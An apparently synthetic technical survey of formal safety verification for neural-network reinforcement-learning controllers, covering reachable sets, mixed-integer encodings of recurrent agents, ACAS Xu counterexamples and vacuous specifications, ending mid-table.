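# Safety verification of reinforcement learning agents with explicit transition models

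## What is verified and what must be specified first

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, to make a series of decisions. After each action in its environment, the agent receives a numerical reward, and it adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, which is a function that maps the agent's observations to actions. Here the policy is a neural network, which might steer a car or keep a pole upright. A policy with a high average reward can still have rare and serious failures, and nobody can find them by reading the network's weights.

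Safety verification aims to prove that an agent never behaves in a forbidden way from any starting state in a given set. Both the set and the forbidden behaviour must be specified precisely. The set usually contains infinitely many states, so test runs alone can't establish the claim. The proof requires analysing the agent's network together with a written rule for how the environment changes. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, did this for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one decision to the next. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, did it for feed-forward networks, which have no memory. In both cases the proof holds only for the starting set, forbidden behaviour and environment rule that people specified beforehand.

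### States, actions and the closed loop

The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) write as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩ in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. S is the set of states, where a state is a full description of the environment at one moment (the positions and speeds of two cars, for example). A is the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R is the reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

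Marzari and colleagues take S and A to be finite. Most work on neural controllers uses real-valued states instead, so a starting set is a region of space rather than a list of states. The reward and γ are used in training but not in verification, which checks the finished policy regardless of the reward it earned.

An agent often cannot observe the full state. An observation function maps the state to what the agent receives, such as a camera image or a position without the speed. A feed-forward policy computes its action from the current observation alone. A recurrent policy also keeps a hidden state, an internal memory that summarises past observations, so the same observation can lead to different actions at different times.

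These parts form a closed loop. The state yields an observation, the policy maps the observation to an action, and the transition model (the written rule for the environment) maps the state and action to the next state, which yields the policy's next observation.

A very small closed loop will serve as the running example. The state is a single number x, and the aim is to bring it to 0. The transition model is x′ = x + u, where u is the action and x′ the next state. The policy observes x directly and computes

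u = −0.5 max(0, x).

The function max(0, x), called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), is a building block of many neural networks, so this policy is a network with one neuron. The starting value of x can be anywhere in [−1, 1].

The policy halves a positive x at each step and leaves a negative x unchanged. From x = 1, the ReLU gives 1, the action is −0.5 and the next state is 0.5, followed by 0.25 and 0.125. From x = 0.4, the next states are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. From x = −0.6, the ReLU gives 0, so the action is 0 and x stays at −0.6. The system is small enough for anyone to read this behavior off the formula, which nobody can do with a few hundred neurons and half a dozen state variables.

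### Single decisions and whole runs

The easiest thing to check about a policy is a single decision. This means choosing a set of inputs, usually all those close to a given input, and checking whether any of them leads to a forbidden action. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses between forward, left and right based on distance readings. With an obstacle straight ahead, the policy must never choose forward, even if every reading is slightly off. Off-the-shelf tools for neural networks can check this without a model of the environment, which helps explain why this kind of check is the most mature. Marzari and colleagues call it step-wise verification, while control researchers usually call it open-loop.

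Multi-step, or closed-loop, verification checks whether every run that starts in a given set X₀ stays outside a given set of unsafe states at every time step.

Passing all the single-decision checks does not answer that question. In the running example, the rule that the policy must never push x away from 0 holds at every state, because the policy pushes a positive x downwards and does not push a negative x. Yet the run from −0.6 never comes closer to 0. Small errors can also build up over a run. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy that is robust at every single step may still end in an unsafe state after many steps.

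The clearest practical case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, it issues one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict". Its designers computed a very large rule table by dynamic programming on a Markov decision process. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, cutting the size to about a thousandth. Those networks became a standard benchmark, mostly for properties of a single decision, such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, command a turn".

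Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the loop instead, under generous assumptions. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Their method usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that ended in a near mid-air collision. In one, the intruder comes up from behind, and the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network commands a turn back into it. In another, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wraps round from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect this jump in the input is the cause.

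None of this contradicts the single-decision properties. Whether a turn is advisable depends on how the aircraft responds and what the networks advise over the following seconds, and checking one decision covers neither. Researchers now run separate competitions for the two problems. VNN-COMP covers networks on their own. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the closed-loop competition, which tested four tools on 12 benchmarks this year.

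### Three kinds of access to an environment

Closed-loop analysis needs some access to the environment, and the kind of access limits the kind of guarantee.

An explicit transition model is a rule that a verifier can analyze, such as a formula, a set of differential equations, or a table of probabilities. Everett and colleagues, for instance, start from known matrices that multiply the state and the action. The verifier can use such a rule to work out what happens to a whole region of states at once.

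Sampling access is the ability to run the environment and record what happens, without being able to inspect its transition rule. A closed-source simulator and a physical robot on a test track both give this kind of access. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) covers the methods for this situation, which search for failing runs or estimate the probability of failure. Each run covers one starting state and one sequence of chance events.

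Random simulation can miss collisions that closed-loop analysis finds. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft were also closing vertically, in batches of 1.5 million, and found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch. In all of these collisions, the aircraft controlled by ACAS Xu was flying at 343 feet per second or slower. The closed-loop analysis found a collision at 964 feet per second, so the simulations alone could have led someone to conclude wrongly that fast aircraft are safe.

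The third kind is recorded data, which consists of logs of past runs, with no way to make new ones. The logs cover only the states that came up and the actions that some earlier policy took. If the new policy would have acted differently at some point, the logs do not show what would have happened next.

People sometimes convert one kind into another. An earlier safety study of ACAS Xu turned records into a simulator by drawing its simulated encounters from probability distributions of actual manoeuvres. Akintunde and colleagues approximated the dynamics of a standard pendulum task with a second ReLU network and used that network as their written model. A proof obtained this way applies to the approximation, whose errors need separate treatment.

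### Reachable sets and the three verdicts

Write f(x; π) for one turn of the closed loop: the state that follows x when policy π is in charge. The reachable set Rₜ contains all states the closed loop can be in after t steps. It follows from a recursion:

R₀ = X₀, Rₜ₊₁ = f(Rₜ; π),

where applying f to a set means applying it to every member. If there are disturbances, Rₜ₊₁ includes the results of all of them. The number of steps over which one checks a property is the horizon, N.

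Everett and colleagues use these sets to state a reach-avoid property, which requires every run to end in a goal set G and never enter a forbidden set Aₜ, which may change with time. The property holds if R_N lies inside G and Rₜ does not intersect Aₜ for any t from 0 to N. Suppose the goal in the running example is to be within 0.2 of zero after three steps without exceeding 1.5. The run from 1 meets both conditions, ending at 0.125. The run from −0.6 does not, and one failing run is enough to refute the property.

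Computing Rₜ exactly usually takes too much computation once the policy is a network of any size. Many methods therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set (often a box) that contains all of Rₜ and possibly some states that no run can reach. If the box does not overlap the forbidden set, no state in Rₜ is forbidden, which proves safety. If it does overlap, the overlap may consist entirely of unreachable states, so reporting a violation could be a false alarm. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes this danger for single networks. A violation is certain if the box lies entirely inside the forbidden set, because all the reachable states then do too.

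A verifier can return a verdict of yes, no or unsure (Everett, 2021, *Neural Network Verification in Control*).

"Proved" means that the property holds for every run from the starting set, given the model.

"Counterexample" means that the verifier has found a specific run that breaks the property. This is often the more useful outcome, because people can see from the run what went wrong. On the pendulum task, where the agent should keep a pendulum upright, Akintunde and colleagues' tool returned a run that starts perfectly upright and at rest. The agent pushes left three times in a row, and the pendulum ends 0.046 radians to the left of vertical, just past the permitted π/70 (about 0.045). A failing run from an ordinary simulator needs checking, since numerical simulation of continuous motion introduces errors. Sasaki and colleagues report that the team behind CORA, one of the tools in the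 2026 competition, first looks for violations with random simulations and then confirms any it finds by set-based analysis.

"Undecided" means that the over-approximation was too coarse to prove the property and no failing run was found, so the property may well be true. The usual remedy is to split the starting set into pieces and analyse each with tighter bounds, though the computation required can grow exponentially.

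A verifier is sound if it never reports an unsafe system as safe, provided that its model is right. It is complete if it can always determine whether a system is safe. A method that relies on one over-approximation can be sound but is generally not complete. Akintunde and colleagues translate the whole problem into a mixed-integer linear program (linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1) and prove that their method is sound and complete, but only for a fixed number of steps. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) shows that without a limit on the number of steps the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case.

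Whether a method is "sound" and "complete" depends on how its authors define those words. Bak and Tran call their method sound and complete, but it rounds the state to a grid before the network receives it, so a "safe" verdict applies to the system with rounding. They prove that ever finer grids will eventually yield either a safety proof for some rounded system or a real collision in the original one. They note that the first outcome does not prove the original system safe.

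### What the verifier must be given

A verification problem has six ingredients. Three published problems illustrate them, the first from Akintunde and colleagues and the other two from the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe.

| Input | Pendulum | Cruise control | Unicycle (simple car model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | recurrent ReLU network, 16 hidden units | feed-forward network, five layers of 20 neurons | feed-forward network, one hidden layer of 500 neurons |
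| Transition model | ReLU network approximating the dynamics | differential equations for two cars, with air drag | differential equations plus an error of at most 0.0001 |
| Observation | angle and angular velocity, with their history | own speed, set speed, distance, relative speed, desired time gap | full state |
| Starting set | angle 0 to π/64, angular velocity 0 to 0.3 | lead car at 90 to 110, own car at 10 to 11, narrow speed ranges | a small box of positions, headings and speeds |
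| Property | angle above −ε at step n | distance at least 10 + 1.4 × own speed | arrive in a box around the origin |
| Horizon | 1 to 8 steps | 5 seconds, 50 decisions | 10 seconds, 50 decisions |

**The policy** must have fixed weights. Retraining invalidates the old proof, so an agent that keeps learning in use would need a new proof after each update. The policy also includes any step that turns the network's outputs into actions. The pendulum network has two outputs, and the agent pushes left or right according to which is larger, so the verifier must analyse that comparison too. The same methods apply however the network was trained. The unicycle controller, for example, learned by imitating a conventional controller.

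**The transition model** takes one of three forms, and the choice changes what a proof means. A deterministic model gives one next state. A model with bounded disturbance gives a set of possible next states, and a proof must cover all of them. Hosseini and colleagues define their environments this way, and Everett and colleagues add noise with known limits but an unknown distribution to each step. A probabilistic model assigns a probability to each next state, so verification usually produces a probability.

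In the running example, x starts at −0.6, and whether it can fall below −1 within five steps depends on the transition model. In the deterministic model it can't, because x never moves. If a disturbance of at most 0.1 in either direction acts at each step, five downward pushes of 0.1 bring x to −1.1, which is a counterexample to the property "x never falls below −1". If a fair coin instead decides between +0.1 and −0.1 at each step, x falls below −1 only when all five pushes are downward, which has probability 1/32, or about 3 per cent. Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, does not fit the bounded form. Everett suggests cutting it off at a confidence interval, but then the guarantee does not cover noise beyond the cut.

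**The observation function** can be trivial, as when the policy receives the full state, or it can hide variables or add sensor noise within known limits. Cameras are the hard case because nobody has a formula for what a runway looks like from a wing. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) follows earlier work on an aircraft taxiing system and replaces the camera with an image generator, a network that produces an 8 × 16 greyscale picture from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that stand for variation in the surroundings. The resulting guarantee covers the pictures this generator can produce, but the proof does not establish whether a real camera would produce different ones.

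**The starting set** limits where the proof applies, so whoever relies on the proof must make sure that real runs begin inside the set. A larger set gives a stronger result but makes it harder to obtain. For ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran found collisions when they allowed the full range of speeds. When they restricted the aircraft using ACAS Xu to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes, with 3.7 million cases. The proof failed at 950 to 1,000 feet per second. With a recurrent policy, the starting set must also fix the initial hidden state, which Akintunde and colleagues set to a vector of zeros.

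**The property** is usually a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. Akintunde and colleagues allow two forms. One requires a condition to hold after exactly k steps. The other requires a condition to become true within k steps and a second condition to hold until then. Hosseini and colleagues also allow properties without a time limit, such as "always" and "eventually".

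**The horizon** depends on both the time to cover and the length of a time step. Physical systems move continuously, but many verifiers work in steps. Bak and Tran, for example, test for a collision only once per second. Their result does not cover what happens between checks, though they note that the method could be extended to do so. Shorter steps bring the model closer to reality and usually improve the controller. They also make the proof harder, because the same period contains more decisions and each one adds some approximation error. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues report that, as a result, earlier methods could verify a smaller region for a faster controller.

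### Proofs of the wrong property

A verifier checks the property it receives, so a correct proof can be useless if that property does not capture what its author intended.

The best-studied case is vacuous truth. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which is true of a system that never makes a request. They call this a serious problem in practice, because users see the positive result and believe that the system is correct. In the running example, the property "whenever x exceeds 2, it falls below 1 within three steps" is vacuously true for every start in [−1, 1], because the policy never pushes upwards and x therefore never exceeds 2. A broken policy that always outputs 0 would also satisfy this property.

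That idle policy also satisfies "x never exceeds 1", which is not vacuous and looks like a sensible safety requirement. Doing nothing often satisfies a pure avoidance property, as when a parked car never hits the car in front. A reach-avoid property, which adds a goal, excludes the idle policy and would also expose the real policy's failure on negative starts.

The pendulum property has a subtler gap. It requires that after n steps the angle is greater than −ε, so the pendulum has not fallen more than ε to the left. It sets no limit on the right, although all the starting states are upright or lean to the right. A policy that let the pendulum topple to the right would satisfy the property for the first several steps. The property also constrains only step n, so Akintunde and colleagues had to check each value of n separately. It was good enough to find the bad run described above, but a "true"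 result would be weak evidence that the agent can balance a pendulum.

Software can catch some of these mistakes. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* recommends suspecting an error in the system or the specification even when verification succeeds. Under one early definition, a property is vacuous if changing some part of the formula doesn't change the verdict, which a program can test. A cruder test, which needs no new theory, is to swap in a policy known to be bad and see whether the proof still succeeds.

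Such tests find properties that are too easy to satisfy, but they help less with a property that is demanding but wrong. In *VerusEval* (2026), language models wrote formal specifications for ordinary software, and an automatic verifier checked the programs against them. About 1.4 per cent of the accepted specifications had conclusions that were provably true whatever the program did. But of the accepted specifications that could be scored against a trusted reference, 46.8 per cent were provably equivalent to it. Equivalence is a strict standard, and some of the rest may have been usable. Even after the verifier accepted a specification, someone still needed to read it and compare it with the program's intended purpose.

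## Exact verification of recurrent agents by mixed-integer programming

The most direct way to verify a closed loop is to write the policy, the environment and the negation of the property as one set of constraints, then have a solver search for a solution. Any solution is a run that breaks the property. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every run. Akintunde and colleagues did this in 2019 for agents with memory. Their method does not over-approximate anything, so given enough time it always proves or disproves the property. However, it handles only piecewise-linear models, checks only a fixed number of steps, and slows down sharply as that number rises.

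### The system and its properties

They define an environment as a tuple (S, O, o, t_E) of states, observations, an observation function and a transition function. Both functions must be linearly definable: a finite list of linear constraints, some with 0/1 variables, must specify exactly which output belongs to which input. Maximums, absolute values and if-then rules with linear conditions qualify, but sine functions do not, so a pendulum model meets the requirement only after its sine term is approximated.

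The agent is a recurrent ReLU network with three weight matrices. At step t it combines the new observation oₜ with its previous hidden state:

hₜ = ReLU(W_mem hₜ₋₁ + W_in oₜ), with h₀ = 0.

The output layer then computes ReLU(W_out hₜ).

The method permits two kinds of property, XᵏC (C holds after exactly k steps) and C₁ U≤ᵏ C₂ (C₂ becomes true within k steps and C₁ holds until then). A condition is a comparison such as "position ≤ 10", or several comparisons joined by "or". The method works with the negation of the condition, which for "A or B" is two constraints that both apply. Conditions can't contain "and", because negating "A and B" would leave a choice between two constraints. Temporal operators can't be nested.

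### One ReLU as four inequalities

A linear constraint can't bend, and a ReLU has a bend at 0. The standard remedy is a variable d that is either 0 or 1 and records which side of the bend the input is on. In the running example, x lies in [−1, 1] and the network computes y = max(0, x). The encoding is

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ d, y ≤ x + 1 − d.

Each value of d gives one branch of the ReLU. If d = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ x. Together with y ≥ x it gives y = x, and y ≥ 0 then allows only non-negative x. If d = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0. Together with y ≥ 0 it gives y = 0, and y ≥ x then allows only x ≤ 0.

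The constants come from the range of the input. For an input z between l and u, the last two inequalities are y ≤ u·d and y ≤ z − l(1 − d). If the constants are too small, the encoding excludes real runs and a proof is worthless. Constants that are far too large keep the encoding correct but give the solver more work. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) used this "big-M" method for feed-forward agents, with one large constant throughout.

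Adding the transition x′ = x − 0.5y completes one step of the loop. With d = 1, x runs from 0 to 1 and x′ = 0.5x runs from 0 to 0.5. With d = 0, x′ = x runs from −1 to 0. The exact reachable set after one step is therefore [−1, 0.5].

The second step needs another copy of the constraints with its own 0/1 variable, so there are four combinations. If both variables are 1, the state halves twice and ends in [0, 0.25]. If both are 0, it stays in [−1, 0]. The mixed combinations require a state that is both non-negative and non-positive, so the state must stay at 0. The exact set after two steps is [−1, 0.25].

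Suppose the property is "x is below 0.2 after two steps". The solver receives the constraints for two steps plus the negation, x₂ ≥ 0.2, and finds the run 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, which violates the property. For "x is below 0.3 after two steps", it finds no violating run, which proves the property. Solvers usually begin by letting each d take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that they can solve quickly. The constraints y ≥ x and y ≥ 0 still hold in this program, so x can't exceed 0.25 after two steps, and the solver can stop without trying all four combinations. When the linear program has a solution, the solver fixes one of the d variables at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the procedure for each value.

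### Unrolling the memory

This encoding needs a network whose signals only move forward, but a recurrent network feeds its hidden state back into itself. For a fixed number of steps n, one can remove this loop by unrolling the network, which means making n copies of the hidden layer and passing the hidden state from each copy to the next.

The third copy needs the third observation, but a feed-forward network takes in all its inputs at the first layer, so it must carry information about later observations forward to the copies that use it. Akintunde and colleagues define two ways to do this. In Input on Start, the first layer multiplies all n observations by W_in at once, and extra nodes carry the results forward. In Input on Demand, the extra nodes carry the raw observations, and each copy multiplies its own observation by W_in.

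Both versions give the same output as the recurrent network on every sequence of n observations. The proof goes layer by layer. The first layer yields ReLU(W_in o₁), which is h₁ because h₀ is zero. If layer t − 1 yields hₜ₋₁ and oₜ is still available, layer t yields ReLU(W_mem hₜ₋₁ + W_in oₜ), which is hₜ by definition. The last layer applies W_out to hₙ. The extra nodes must pass their values on unchanged, since a ReLU there would turn a negative angle into 0. The proof covers only sequences of length n, so the verifier needs a new unrolling for each step of the run.

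### The algorithm

For a property XᵏC, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. Start with the constraints that define the starting set.
2. For each step n from 0 to k − 1, add three groups of constraints. The observation function links the state xₙ to the observation oₙ. The unrolled network links all observations so far to the action aₙ. The transition function links xₙ and aₙ to the next state.
3. Add the negation of C for the final state.
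4. Run the solver. Return False if it finds a solution and True if there is none.

For C₁ U≤ᵏ C₂, it calls the solver as it goes.

1. Start with the constraints that define the starting set.
2. Add the negation of C₂ for the current state, which keeps only the runs that have not reached C₂ yet. If no run remains, return True.
3. Look for a remaining run whose current state breaks C₁. If there is one, return False.
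4. Extend the runs by one step and go back to 2. If some run has still not reached C₂ after k steps, return False.

In the running example, the property "x stays at or below 1 until it is at or below 0.3, within three steps" can be decided after two steps. At the start, no run exceeds 1, and only the runs above 0.3 remain to be checked. One step halves their values to between 0.15 and 0.5, and the runs still above 0.3 remain. The next step halves their values to between 0.15 and 0.25. No run remains, so the answer is True.

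Each group of constraints encodes its function exactly, so the solutions correspond one to one with the runs. The algorithm therefore returns True if and only if the property holds.

### The pendulum experiment

RNSVerify was tested on a pendulum task in which the pendulum starts upright or leaning slightly to the right, with no motion to the left. The agent could push left (−1) or right (+1). It was trained by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. RNSVerify checked whether the pendulum could be more than ε to the left of vertical after n steps, for ε = π/10, π/30, π/50 and π/70 and for n from one to eight.

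The table gives the problem sizes and the solver's times for ε = π/10, on a laptop-class processor.

| Steps | Variables, Input on Start | Variables, Input on Demand | Seconds, Input on Start | Seconds, Input on Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 | 0.056 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 736 | 620 | 0.052 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 1,455 | 1,055 | 0.372 | 0.247 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 2.578 | 2.176 |
| 5 | 3,917 | 2,237 | 20.57 | 10.04 |
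| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 | 73.97 | 13.99 |
| 7 | 8,171 | 3,915 | 54.30 | 31.93 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693.2 | 0.689 |

Input on Demand builds smaller problems because it represents each waiting observation with two numbers, an angle and an angular velocity, while Input on Start uses 16, one for each hidden unit. The paper states that Input on Demand was faster in all cases, but its reported times show Input on Start slightly ahead in five of the two- and three-step cases. Input on Demand was faster in every case with four or more steps.

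The drop to 0.689 seconds at eight steps makes sense given how far the pendulum can move. According to the equations in the 2018 paper, each step changes the angular velocity by 0.75 sin θ + 0.15a, where θ is the angle and a the push, and then changes the angle by 0.05 times the new angular velocity. The worst possible outcome from this starting set occurs when the pendulum starts upright and at rest and the policy pushes left at every step. The pendulum is then 0.046 radians to the left after three steps, 0.079 after four, 0.123 after five, 0.248 after seven and 0.334 after eight. The four limits are about 0.314, 0.105, 0.063 and 0.045 radians.

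So in 16 of the 32 combinations of ε and n, no policy could have broken the property, and the answer had to be True. In the other 16, Input on Demand always finished in about 0.7 seconds or less, whereas some proofs that the property held took 10 to 32 seconds, which suggests that the solver found a failing run each time. The published counterexample, at three steps and ε = π/70, is this worst case. The agent therefore seems to have failed wherever failure was physically possible, and the True verdicts seem to be no evidence that it is safe.

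### What "sound and complete" covers

The soundness and completeness theorem applies to the agent together with the ReLU network that replaces the pendulum's equations. That network was built by the method of the 2018 paper, in which the team trained small networks to approximate sine and cosine and combined them into a model of the pendulum.

Nobody bounded the difference between the substitute network and the pendulum in the way a proof would need. The 2018 paper allows any error measure in its definition and suggests the average difference over sample points, which can be small even when the error at a particular state is large. It also cites the theorem that networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but that theorem doesn't establish how close a given trained network is. The 2019 paper reports no error figure for its pendulum network.

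One of the 2018 traces starts at an angle of 0.049 and an angular velocity of 0.115, and the agent pushes with −1.54. The substitute gives a new angular velocity of −0.075, while the equations give about −0.079. This error of about 0.004 is harmless in one step, but each later step starts from a slightly wrong state. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that longer runs need finer approximations.

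Anyone can check a counterexample by replaying it in the original equations. When replayed, the three-step run ends at −0.0464, past the limit of −0.0449, so the failure is real and not an effect of the substitute. A True verdict is harder to check because it covers infinitely many runs, which no finite number of replays can confirm. Extending it to the real pendulum would require a worst-case bound on the substitute's error, included in the model as a disturbance.

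Solvers also compute with rounded numbers. Gurobi, which all these tools use, allows constraint violations of up to one millionth by default. The 2018 paper notes that rounding could in theory produce a wrong verdict, though it reports no such case.

### Why longer horizons cost more

For a feed-forward agent, each extra step adds one more copy of the same constraints. The 2018 pendulum problem had about 973 variables per step, 246 of them binary, so its size grew linearly with the horizon. Unrolling a recurrent agent makes the problem grow faster, because step n adds a new network of n layers, each carrying the observations not yet processed. The number of values carried in that network grows with the square of n, so the total over all steps grows with the cube. The problem sizes in the table fit a cubic exactly for both methods.

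Solving time also depends on how many ReLUs have an input that might be positive or negative. Each of these needs a 0/1 variable, which can double the number of combinations to check. The 2018 paper proves that deciding whether the loop can reach a given set is NP-complete, even for a single step. A failing run is therefore easy to check once found, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

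Real problems are often much easier than the worst case. Eight steps of the running example have 256 combinations, but only two of them contain any run other than the one that stays at 0. The feed-forward pendulum at eight steps had nearly 2,000 binary variables, and the solver finished in 77 to 150 seconds. Difficulty depends largely on how many ReLUs are truly undecided, and wide starting sets and long horizons both increase that number.

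### Environments with several possible next states

The 2019 environment is deterministic. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to environments where an action can have up to b results, each given by its own piecewise-linear function. The agents in this paper have no memory. Because runs can branch, the properties specify whether something holds on every path or on at least one path. The paper expands a 2020 conference version.

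The branches can be encoded as a single large program, in which 0/1 variables select the branch, or as separate small programs, one for each sequence of branches, that can be solved in parallel. Neither encoding is better in general. In one test, an agent crossed a slippery 3 × 3 grid and could slide to either side of its chosen direction. Proving that it avoided the holes for eight steps took 3,476 seconds with the single program and 10 seconds with the separate programs. The single program's bounds were loose because they had to cover every branch, whereas each separate program could compute every next state exactly. The total time for the separate programs still roughly tripled with each step, as expected with three outcomes per action.

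The other test used VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. An intruder was 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which was descending towards it. At an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, the tool proved that the vertical separation was above 100 feet at each of the first ten seconds. At 22.5, it found a run in which the separation shrank to 97.7 feet after three seconds. The single program took under half a second per check for both results. Checks took much longer near the borderline between safe and unsafe starts. A ten-second check took 1,761 seconds at 40 feet per second and timed out after an hour at 43.5. A pilot following an advisory can choose any acceleration in a continuous range, but the model includes only three values from that range, so a True verdict doesn't cover the accelerations in between.

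Akintunde and colleagues also showed that verifying safety over a limited number of steps is coNP-complete, the counterpart of the 2018 result. Verifying the full branching logic over a limited number of steps is harder, at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

Without a limit on the number of steps, verification is undecidable even in a deterministic environment. The proof builds a loop that simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Two real numbers store the tape to the left and right of the machine's head as decimal digits 0, 1 and 2. Moving the head shifts a digit from one number to the other, which takes only multiplication, addition and rounding down. A general verifier could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is known to be impossible.

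Hosseini and colleagues reject this construction in a footnote because rounding down produces jumps and a ReLU network is continuous. A ReLU network can't round down exactly over the whole range, but the proof needs it to do so only at values that encode a tape. After multiplication by 10, these values lie between 0 and 0.23, between 1 and 1.23, or between 2 and 2.23, so a continuous function can be flat on each interval and rise in the gaps. The result holds either way, because they also prove it from the fact that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. Both proofs rely on numbers with unlimited digits. They rule out a method that works for every system but leave open whether a particular controller can be verified.

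### Invariants in place of copies

To avoid the computation that copying the network adds over long horizons, one can try to reason about a single copy at an unspecified time. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) does this with an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step.

Jacoby and colleagues give the example of a network with one memory cell. At each step it adds the new input to the stored value, applies a ReLU, outputs the result and stores it. Inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the question is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. Unrolling would require five copies of the network. Their method keeps one copy, turns the memory into an ordinary input and adds another input for the time t. The invariant is that the memory holds at most 3(t − 1). This is true at t = 1, when the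 memory is 0. Each step adds at most 3, so if the invariant holds at step t, the memory holds at most 3t at step t + 1. That value is also the output at step t, so the output is at most 15 by step five and cannot reach 16.

The single copy has one more neuron than the original network, regardless of the horizon. But the invariant is an over-approximation, so an apparent violation may rely on a memory value that the network could never hold at that time. The tool then has to adjust the invariant and try again. Finding a useful invariant is hard in general, so the tool fills in templates such as "at most some multiple of t". Jacoby and colleagues report that their method was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling on speaker-recognition networks.

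These methods verify a network on its own, with inputs that can take any value in a range at every step. In a closed loop, however, each observation depends on the previous action. Treating observations as arbitrary would discard this dependence, which a controller needs in order to work, and would make many true properties unprovable.

Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, applied both ideas to the closed-loop system. For a fixed horizon, they define the hidden state at each step by constraints on the previous hidden state. The verifier keeps the hidden-state constraints from the previous step and adds one layer, instead of building a new unrolling. This encoding is still exact and needs fewer variables.

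To prove that C always holds, the method computes the set of all actions the agent could take while C holds, then checks that none of them leads out of C. If the check succeeds, the property is proved for all time. If it fails, the property may still be true, as the running example shows. In that example, let C be "x lies in [−1, 1]", which always holds. The policy's actions range from −0.5 to 0. The check as written pairs every state in C with every action in this range, including x = −1 with −0.5, which leads to −1.5, outside C. The policy takes the action −0.5 only at x = 1, so this violation never occurs.

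### Full temporal logic

Hosseini and colleagues removed most of the remaining restrictions in 2025. Their method handles several agents, several possible next states and all of linear temporal logic, including nested properties such as "the agent eventually reaches a landmark and stays there". It first tries a fast over-approximation that propagates intervals through the loop. If the intervals are too wide to prove the property, the exact method still uses them to eliminate 0/1 variables. A ReLU needs no 0/1 variable if the intervals show that its input is always positive, which makes it the identity, or always negative, which makes it 0. In the running example with starts in [0.5, 1], every ReLU is active at every step, so no 0/1 variables remain.

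For properties without a time limit they use two further techniques.

To prove "always", they look for a set that contains all the starting states and that no step leaves. In the running example, one step takes [−1, 1] to [−1, 0.5], which lies inside [−1, 1], so x never leaves [−1, 1]. The 2018 paper already contained a version of this idea, which was to combine the reachable sets step by step and stop when a step adds no new states. The search may never stop, because the problem is undecidable.

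To refute "eventually", they look for a lasso, which is a run that returns to an earlier state, including the agent's memory, without having met the condition. Such a run can repeat the loop forever and never meet it. In the running example, the run from −0.6 is a lasso after one step, so it refutes "x eventually comes within 0.2 of zero".

The lasso algorithm as printed can report false violations, because it checks only whether the sets of states reached at two different times overlap, and they can overlap without any run repeating a state. Suppose the running example starts in [0.3, 1] and the property is "x eventually falls to 0.2". Every run satisfies this within three steps, but after one step the states still above 0.2 extend up to 0.5. They overlap the starting set, so the printed test would report a violation. A solver can avoid this error by requiring two states of the same run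 to be equal. The validity of the paper's refutations for a pendulum that should eventually swing upright depends on whether the software does this.

The "always" results concern a cart that balances a pole, where the pole's angle must never exceed a limit and the cart must stay within 1 of the centre. The tool proved this property within 12 seconds for each of four limits for a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units, and refuted it in under three seconds for a policy with a single layer of 16. For a policy with one layer of 32, it found a proof at the tightest limit in 41 seconds but ran out of time (10,000 seconds) at two looser limits, even though the first proof also covers them. Like the 2019 pendulum property, the formula limits the angle on one side only. The dynamics are again piecewise-linear approximations of equations with sines and cosines, so the proofs apply only to the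 approximation. On the real cart, even a small error could move the state outside the invariant set.

The most direct comparison of the three generations uses a simulated lunar lander in wind, controlled by a policy with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The property limits the lander's tilt after a given number of steps. Each entry below gives the range of times in seconds across three tilt limits.

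| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Recursive encoding (2023) | With interval bounds (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
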